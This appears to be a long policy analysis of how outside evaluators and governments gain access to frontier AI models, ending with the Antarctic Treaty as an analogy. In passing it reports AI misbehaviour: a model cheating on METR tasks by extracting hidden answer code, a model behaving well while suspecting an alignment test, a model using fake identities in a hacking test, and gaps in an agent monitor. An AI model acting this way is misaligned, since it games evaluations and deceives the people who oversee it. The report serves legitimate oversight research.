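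OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has piloted this approach with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. According to an article in Lawfare, it could work at scale today. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more cautious. It says the technology is ready only at a limited scale and for less sensitive computations, and that the most sensitive ones would require serious investment in secure data centres. That caution seems right for rivals. Anthropic and the British institute are on good terms, but a Chinese developer using Nvidia's hardware would have to trust security features designed by an American company.

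A score is also hard to interpret without the test questions. If a Chinese institute reports that an American model failed a secret test, the developer cannot tell whether the test was fair or what to repair. The institute could publish a digital fingerprint of the questions beforehand and the questions themselves later. That would prove it had not changed the questions, but it would not show that the questions were good.

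## Levels of access to AI models, and the terms attached

The meaning of a test result depends on the questions, how much of the model the testers could see, and who decided what they could publish. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders see far more than before. OpenAI's first agreements, two months later, fell well short of that promise.

### Four lines of access

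An access agreement has to settle what the developer opens, to whom, for how long, and with what right to publish.

Most outsiders can only send questions to the finished product and receive answers, with all the safeguards switched on. A developer can also offer a helpful-only version, or show the model's visible reasoning, which is the text many models write while working on a problem. It can go further and let testers examine the weights, question earlier checkpoints, or read company records such as training logs and incident reports. The kind of access researchers need depends on what they are studying. Someone investigating a company's monitoring, for example, may need its incident reports but not the weights.

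Developers may give access to the general public, a chosen organization, or a named person who has passed a security check. The length of access matters because good tests take time to build. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they mostly catch obvious problems. Longer access takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change during testing, so the version evaluators test may differ from the one that goes on sale.

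Publication rights are easy to overlook because readers seldom see the contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from some of them. Testers could use their work for non-commercial research but needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing it. OpenAI's confidential information included the contract terms and the outputs of any unreleased model. A tester who found something alarming in a model that was never released would therefore have needed permission to report it, and perhaps also to explain why they had not reported it. OpenAI says it reviews manuscripts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and both METR and Apollo have published after such a review.

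### What each access level can show

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, based on both the depth of access to a model and the amount of information about it.

At AL1, testers have "black-box" access: they can send prompts to the model but not look inside it. The developer shares little other information, perhaps the model's standing instructions and a list of its safeguards. Black-box access can include the model's visible reasoning, as well as helpful-only versions and even checkpoints, as long as testers can only prompt these versions and not inspect their internals.

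Being able to send a model prompts and read its answers is enough to show that it can do something dangerous, because one clear success proves it. This access is much less useful for showing that a model cannot. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. The tester would need about 30,000 harmless answers in a row to be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. If users asked a million times, they would get the dangerous answer about 100 times.

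AL2 adds a limited view of the internals ("grey-box" access) and more information, such as how much dangerous material got past the filters on the training data. Testers may, for example, see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. They can multiply these probabilities to work out how likely a particular answer is without waiting for the model to produce it, though they still have to think of the answer. They can also train the model further on their own data, which may bring out an ability that its refusals had hidden. This gives a better estimate of the most a model can do.

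With AL3, or "white-box" access, testers can see and change all of the model's internal calculations. They can also read the developer's full test reports and search the training data under supervision. They can look for hidden behaviour that has not appeared in any answer so far. If they find none, that is stronger evidence of its absence than the same result at the other levels, though it is still not proof.

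Deeper access also carries more risk. Word probabilities can reveal something about a model's design, and white-box access might help a thief reconstruct some of its weights. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers or having testers work on site. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for even larger jumps or when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They think the levels match three standards in the European code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative processes".

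The levels are broad, and one extra item within a level can change how a result is interpreted. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose, which was that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model answered almost every question correctly, which was reassuring. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52 percent of the samples it found clear signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a control condition. Apollo could not have known from the answers alone that the good behaviour might have depended on that suspicion.

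### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. METR could query the finished model and a "railfree" version, read the raw reasoning, and use OpenAI's guide to setting up the tests. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of human work) that it completes half the time. The measurement was unreliable because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

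METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. On this central question, the outside evaluator relied partly on long-term trends and partly on other test results that OpenAI had produced and shared.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR thinks it is reasonable for developers to check for trade secrets, and had an informal understanding that the review would cover only that. It says it did not change any conclusions or soften its tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

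A developer's right to block publication can mislead the public even if the developer seldom uses it. Suppose evaluators complete ten studies and four find serious problems. If developers block two of those four, the public sees eight reports, and only a quarter of them describe serious problems. Evaluators can reduce this distortion by announcing each study beforehand, so that people notice when a report does not appear, and by saying what they had to leave out.

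METR had accepted similar terms for its earlier study of four companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

In the Sol evaluation, METR saw it as a good sign that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misbehaviour. But if a later model misbehaved less, it might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid detection. Testing just before release could not settle this, and METR wrote that telling the difference requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

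### The September promises

The Hugging Face hack in July made this argument more urgent. Apollo Research argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposed using embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer's offices and systems.

Anthropic pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and on September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising "employee-like access." The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18, welcomed similar posts by Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The Forum is a network of evaluation organizations that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, founded and chairs. More than 200 people eventually signed the letter, according to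 Transluce's *Governance*.

The letter asked developers to bring in several organizations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. No developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.

Four days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that the principles included time to fix problems before publication. At the end of the month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the developer's decisions.

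### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no details. Korbak said the company told him orally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email, but that it had given her that access for recruiting and she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believed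 the company had punished all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter reported by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, the dismissals could make embedded evaluation harder. Evaluators learn a lot from conversations, and employees who think that talking to METR could get them fired will probably say less. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or to narrow outsiders' access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR within weeks, but the autumn's agreements did limit contact with staff.

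### The November pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. The scopes below come from Transluce's announcement and from OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organization | What it studies | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, some staff |
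| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Model internals, with Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

Apollo's team of six has four months and plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions, and it calls this right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency". This right is a clear improvement on the 2025 contract excerpts, which made the terms themselves confidential.

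The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee cannot easily speak to Apollo in private.

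Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes even tighter terms on publication. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks on site from early December. They can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about such models. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. OpenAI covers computing and equipment, but Transluce accepts no payment.

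METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but for now only on a single training run. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work, which is useful to OpenAI but gives the public little independent check.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work.

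In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a further complaint from Apollo, whose head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was confining the work to "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already judged the terms too restrictive for a credible embedded evaluation. If this report from a small news site is accurate, Apollo may be unable to firmly answer some of its questions, such as whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI during internal use.

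Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did, but in mid-November NPR still described its programme only as something the company had said it would set up. Outside study of Anthropic has continued in other ways. METR spent three weeks testing the company's safeguards from the inside before the pledge, and in November it published an assessment of how much Anthropic's use of AI speeds up its model development. That assessment drew wide attention, but it covered only one question and did not fulfil the promise of employee-level access.

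### Reasons for the limits, and replies

Developers have good reason to be cautious, since visitors may carry secrets to a competitor and publishing an unfixed weakness could help an attacker. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to talk to people not on the approved list.

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) supports both deep access and a delay before publication. For three weeks, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested the system that watches OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs when they began, a gap that nobody could have found by questioning a model. The October report described the system as it stood in July, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

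Security is a good reason to require an on-site workspace and to remove technical details from a report. It is a weaker reason to ban publishing any results about internal models, since a finding such as "this model lied to its users in 5 percent of tests" need not reveal how OpenAI trained it. It also doesn't explain why evaluators with access to secret training records cannot read staff messages about the same training run. Employees' privacy might be a better reason for that restriction, but OpenAI could protect their privacy by opening only the relevant work channels.

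Some critics also doubt the evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that many of the Forum's twelve members share staff and funding with the AI industry and with charities linked to effective altruism. He traces the idea of embedding to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for a government regulator, whereas OpenAI chose its own assessors and can decline to invite them back.

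That last power is hard for any rule to remove. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's standard for independent evaluation, AEF-1, cannot stop evaluators from softening a report to protect their future access, and that its employment check misses pending job offers. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which may help with job offers. A right of access that does not depend on the developer's goodwill would be the best protection against the pressure to preserve future access.

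### Vetted users and outside auditors

Some organizations get special access to a model to use it rather than to study it. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organizations to secure their software, under the name Project Glasswing (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). The current successor to Mythos Preview, Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is publicly available and has stronger safeguards. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

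OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the US government had approved, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*. Vetted users may get a more powerful or less restricted model than the public, but this access does not entitle them to the model's checkpoints or the company's records.

Auditors may examine a company's procedures without testing a model at all. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start before those standards exist. OpenAI presented its November pilots as part of its commitments under the accord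 but, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

### The Kenyan team's chances

Probably no frontier developer today would grant the Kenyan team's request as it stands. The team is not a vetted user securing its own software, and a company that needs an auditor is unlikely to hire eight university researchers.

OpenAI's pilots come closest to what the team wants. Outside access to checkpoints is older than the pilots. OpenAI said in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3. On the scale of Charnock and colleagues, merely questioning checkpoints is black-box access, the shallowest kind. The team also wants an engineer to explain what changed between checkpoints, which is harder to grant because it could expose the training methods OpenAI most wants to protect.

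The team also lacks a track record, whereas Apollo had already done several studies with OpenAI before its pilot began. The Kenyans' best chance would be to join an organization that OpenAI already trusts, which would bring them under that organization's agreement. On terms like Transluce's, OpenAI would screen each of them and pay for the computing but not their wages. They would also have to work on site instead of remotely from Kenya, and pay for six weeks of travel and lodging.

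What the team could publish would depend on its contract. Apollo's terms would let the team report whether training rewarded deception, though OpenAI could ask it to leave out some of the evidence. Under the 2025 excerpts, results from unreleased checkpoints would be OpenAI's confidential information. The team could write about its method for detecting deception if OpenAI approved the text, but it could reuse the work only for non-commercial purposes, even if the method saved OpenAI millions of dollars.

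## Which governments get to test the models

A government that wants to test a closed model needs access to it, which it can get in three ways. The developer may consent. The law may require anyone who sells the model in the country to provide access. Or the government may have power over the developer because the company is based there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in the United States, and in September 2026 the White House used that power to decide when Britain could test new American models.

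### Access by consent

Most government testing so far has depended on developers' consent. In May 2026 the US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on the goodwill of developers, who have let it test models before release since the government set it up in 2023.

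A developer that agrees to testing can still launch before the testers have finished. In April 2026 the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks. Its experts also found a universal jailbreak, a way to broadly bypass a model's safeguards, in six hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI then said it had dealt with the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. OpenAI released the model even though the institute had been unable to test that final version properly.

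OpenAI may well have fixed the flaw, but the public had to rely on the company's own claim that it had. An access agreement could prevent this by requiring a retest of the final safeguards before launch, with a limit of perhaps a week so that a slow tester could not delay a release indefinitely. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, went further and argued that no developer should decide whether such a model is safe to release.

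### The American order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary system for early government access. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes roughly this procedure:

1. Several agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
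3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

An earlier draft of the order allowed the government 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that this part does not authorize a mandatory licence for AI models.

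The procedure has a narrow purpose. Its threshold depends on hacking ability, so a model that was good at deceiving its developer but mediocre at breaking into computers might not be covered. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) also reports that the review will apply only to closed models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the work, because they do not depend on developers' money. Security agencies would still make the final decision. This would make the American tests more reliable but would not give other countries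 access to them.

The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. One of the unknowns Conner (2026) lists in *The Many Open Questions* is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The order itself does not mention foreign governments.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could compel companies as well as ask them. On June 12, it sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law, which restricts what American companies may supply to foreigners. The directive required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for all its customers.

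Most of what is publicly known about the directive comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that defenders used this ability every day. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should be done under a law with a fair and transparent process.

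The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of such export controls. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that two weeks later the administration approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model. Both models were available again by July 1.

An order worded like this one would also stop foreign safety researchers. British government testers are foreign nationals, and so are the eight members of the Kenyan team. If the team's six weeks of work on a developer's checkpoints had begun in early June, and the directive had covered those checkpoints, the developer would have had to lock them out even if it wanted the study to continue.

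The directive also changed how people understood the voluntary framework. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the government as dictating which companies could use new models early, while the White House called the arrangement voluntary.

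The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, so cooperation is voluntary in name only. The think tank criticizes the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI's chief executive did tell employees that a limited launch was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). But Axios' source said OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before the Anthropic directive, so fear of similar treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation.

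### Washington and the British testers

In early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests of its models. In July the institute had found that the previous version, Mythos 5, had used fake identities in a hacking test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had neither explained the omission nor linked it to that finding. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners.

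On September 24 Politico offered an explanation, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official as justifying the request on the grounds that these were "American companies" and that the White House did the same with "every new frontier model".

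A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it had no access to Anthropic's model. Neither company would comment, and the White House did not reply to either news organization. There is fairly good evidence that the request was made, but its wording and date are not public, and neither is OpenAI's response. The request is probably why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic has not said so.

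The official's claim about "every new frontier model" is harder to assess. Anthropic said in a June statement that the British institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, alongside the US government. That is consistent with a policy of American review first only if the Americans finished their part before the British began, and the statement doesn't give the order.

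The White House had a reasonable security argument. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could help an attacker, and each organization that holds it early is another place it might leak from. The policy makes less sense for models that are already on sale. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request appeared to cover Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on September 22. By the time the story was published, British testers could presumably use the public versions like any other customer, but they had lost the chance to report problems before the launch.

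A rule that gives US agencies access to a model first and Britain second can easily leave Britain with no access before release. This would happen if the US agencies took the full 30 days and the developer released the model on day 31. Testing in both countries at once, or reserving the last ten days for the British institute, would avoid this. A second team might also find a jailbreak that the first had missed.

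On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request, within three weeks of making it, so that American developers could again give Britain early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Straits Times, attributed the news to the Telegraph and noted no immediate reply from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, summarized the Telegraph's account, which credited private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and said the restored access included Google DeepMind's models. Better evidence came in December, when the institute published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which showed that at least Anthropic was sharing models again.

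Britain regained access as a favour, and its legal position did not change. Narayan planned to tell AI companies the next day that they could not be left to regulate themselves. But the amendments reported at the time covered how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches, and would not give the institute a right to test any models.

### The European Commission's power to evaluate

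The European Union, unlike Britain, can compel developers to give it access to their models for testing. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by evaluating the models itself. It can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the company has complied with the Act, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. It can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

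A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU.

This power depends on the developer wanting to sell in Europe. A company that finds the demands too heavy can keep a model off the European market and forgo the revenue. Kenya could pass an identical law, but a developer would lose far less revenue by leaving Kenya. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers accidents during internal testing, and the dispute could affect the investigations the Commission is planning into Anthropic and OpenAI.

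American and European law could also conflict. If the Commission demanded access to a model and the Commerce Department then forbade its developer to let any foreign national use it, the developer could not obey both. It would probably obey the government with jurisdiction over its offices and staff, and withdraw the model from Europe.

### Proposals for government evaluators

Some members of Congress want the US government to have a stronger right of access to AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside them. OpenAI can now choose not to invite its assessors back, but a developer could not do this with the government's evaluators. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time given that developers release new models every few months.

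In December 2026, the newsletter Transformer compared the draft with two other proposals. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. The Center for American Progress says any power to restrict a model should come with public disclosure and court review, protections that Anthropic did not have in June.

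Government evaluators would solve the problem of consent only for the United States. Other countries would still depend on what the Americans chose to tell them.

### The network of institutes

In December 2025 the international network of AI safety institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates the network, whose ten members include Kenya and the United States.

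The members run joint tests, mainly to learn how to make their measurements consistent. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, in November 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A later exercise tested models in ten languages, including Swahili, and another examined whether AI agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud and hacking. Llama's open weights make it convenient for comparing methods, but testing it does not help Kenya's government examine an unreleased OpenAI model.

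The network has no published arrangement for sharing access to closed models. Each member negotiates with developers on its own, and even Britain's role as coordinator did not protect its access in September. Members do share methods, which would help a country make good use of any access it got.

### What other countries receive

States outside the network can read published test results, use commercial models and download open ones. China has its own AI safety body but does not belong to the network. Friendly governments sometimes learn more through private briefings. OpenAI reportedly briefed America's closest intelligence allies about GPT-5.4-Cyber, a hacking model, but a briefing does not let governments check the company's claims. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to American organizations and the British institute, and central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere worried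 that this put them at a disadvantage.

For many governments, the best Chinese models are therefore easier to study than the best American ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of its V4 model that same month and estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier. Any government with enough computing power and skilled staff can test such a model thoroughly, but the results may not apply to the closed models its citizens use.

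The UN's scientific panel is meant to give every country a shared account of the evidence. Its 40 members serve as individuals and assess existing research. They can read papers, developers' safety reports and whatever the institutes publish, but they have no right to query an unreleased model, inspect its weights or see a company's incident records. If a contract forbids an evaluator to publish what it found in a model used only inside OpenAI, the panel will not see that finding and will have to leave it out of its annual report to governments.

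## Access in return for doing research: the Antarctic Treaty

Most countries have no legal right to examine the AI models their citizens use. Under the Antarctic Treaty, by contrast, any country may do research in Antarctica, and one that does enough can gain a vote on how the continent is governed and the right to inspect other countries' stations.

The treaty grew out of the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, when twelve countries did research in Antarctica. President Eisenhower invited the twelve to Washington, where they signed it on December 1, 1959 (Press and McGee, 2026, *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*). They included the United States and the Soviet Union, which were then in a nuclear arms race, and seven countries that claimed parts of the continent.

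### What the treaty requires

*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) covers the area south of latitude 60°S. Article I reserves it for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though countries may use soldiers and military equipment to support research. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste.

Article II guarantees freedom of research, and Article III requires countries to share their research plans, exchange scientists between stations and expeditions, and make their observations and results freely available. These duties apply only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", so a country can hold something back without clearly breaking the treaty.

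Article IV sets aside the question of who owns the land. Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and Britain all have claims, some of which overlap, and other countries recognize none of them. A country that signs the treaty does not give up its claim or accept anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, nothing a country does in Antarctica can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one. A British scientist can therefore work at an Argentine station without either government conceding anything.

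Under Article VII, each country with a vote can appoint observers who have "complete freedom of access at any time" to every part of Antarctica. They can enter any station, board ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading there, and fly over any area. The inspected country has no say in who comes, whereas Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the assessors it sends. Article VIII makes observers answerable only to their own country's courts for what they do on duty. To make inspection easier, all parties must announce their expeditions, stations and any military personnel in advance.

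Finally, Article IX provides for regular meetings, which now take place every year. The twelve founders have a permanent vote, while countries that join later have a vote only while they do substantial research. A measure takes effect only when all the countries entitled to vote on it have approved it.

### How a country gains a vote

The treaty has 58 parties, and 29 of them, called Consultative Parties, have a vote. They are the 12 founders and 17 countries that qualified later. The other 29 may attend the annual meetings but take no part in decisions. The founders made this distinction deliberately. According to the editorial *Achieving Consultative Party Status* (2016), they had already shown a significant interest in the continent and assumed that they were best able to manage it.

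Kenya is not a party. The lists published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) include only one African country, South Africa. If Kenya wanted a vote, it would have to do the following:

1. Join the treaty, which any member of the United Nations may do without asking the existing parties.
2. Join the 1991 environmental protocol and approve those of its annexes that are in force.
3. Do substantial research in Antarctica. The treaty gives two examples, setting up a station and sending an expedition.
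4. Notify the United States, which keeps the treaty's official documents, and supply evidence of its past and planned research. The United States passes this on to the other voting countries.
5. Persuade all 29 of them to agree at an annual meeting.

The first two steps are mostly paperwork. The third is expensive, and it is vague because the parties have never agreed how much research is enough. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, says that the parties now also seem to consider whether an applicant has a stable national programme, publishes its results where others can find them, and cooperates with other countries. The fifth step is political, and it has recently stopped every applicant.

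In 2021 Canada applied for consultative status, which would give it a vote. Its case was strong when measured by number of papers. *Demonstration of "substantial research activity" to acquire consultative status* (Gray and Hughes, 2016) reports 713 papers about Antarctica with a Canadian author from 2011 to 2015. The median for countries with a vote was 397, and Czechia, which had gained its vote in 2014, had 153. But Canada has no station of its own in Antarctica, and Russia and China questioned whether it did enough research there.

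Canada's application also became tied to that of Belarus, which had applied in 2019, and opposition to one made opposition to the other more likely. Belarus supported Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine has a vote. At the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, Japan asked the parties to judge each application on its own merits. Russia again objected that Canada lacked infrastructure and a full national programme, while other parties questioned how accessible Belarus's research was and how much it cooperated with countries other than Russia. Türkiye had strong support but was not approved either, and a procedural problem kept Colombia's request from being heard.

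Paper counts are a rough measure, since a paper with authors from three countries counts once for each. Still, Canada's science is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. The Netherlands gained a vote in 1990 without building a station or announcing plans to build one.

Countries that already have a vote face no comparable test. Article IX gives countries that joined the treaty later a vote only "during such times" as they do substantial research, but there is no procedure for checking that they still do, and a country that had stopped could lose its vote only if it agreed.

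### Decision by consensus

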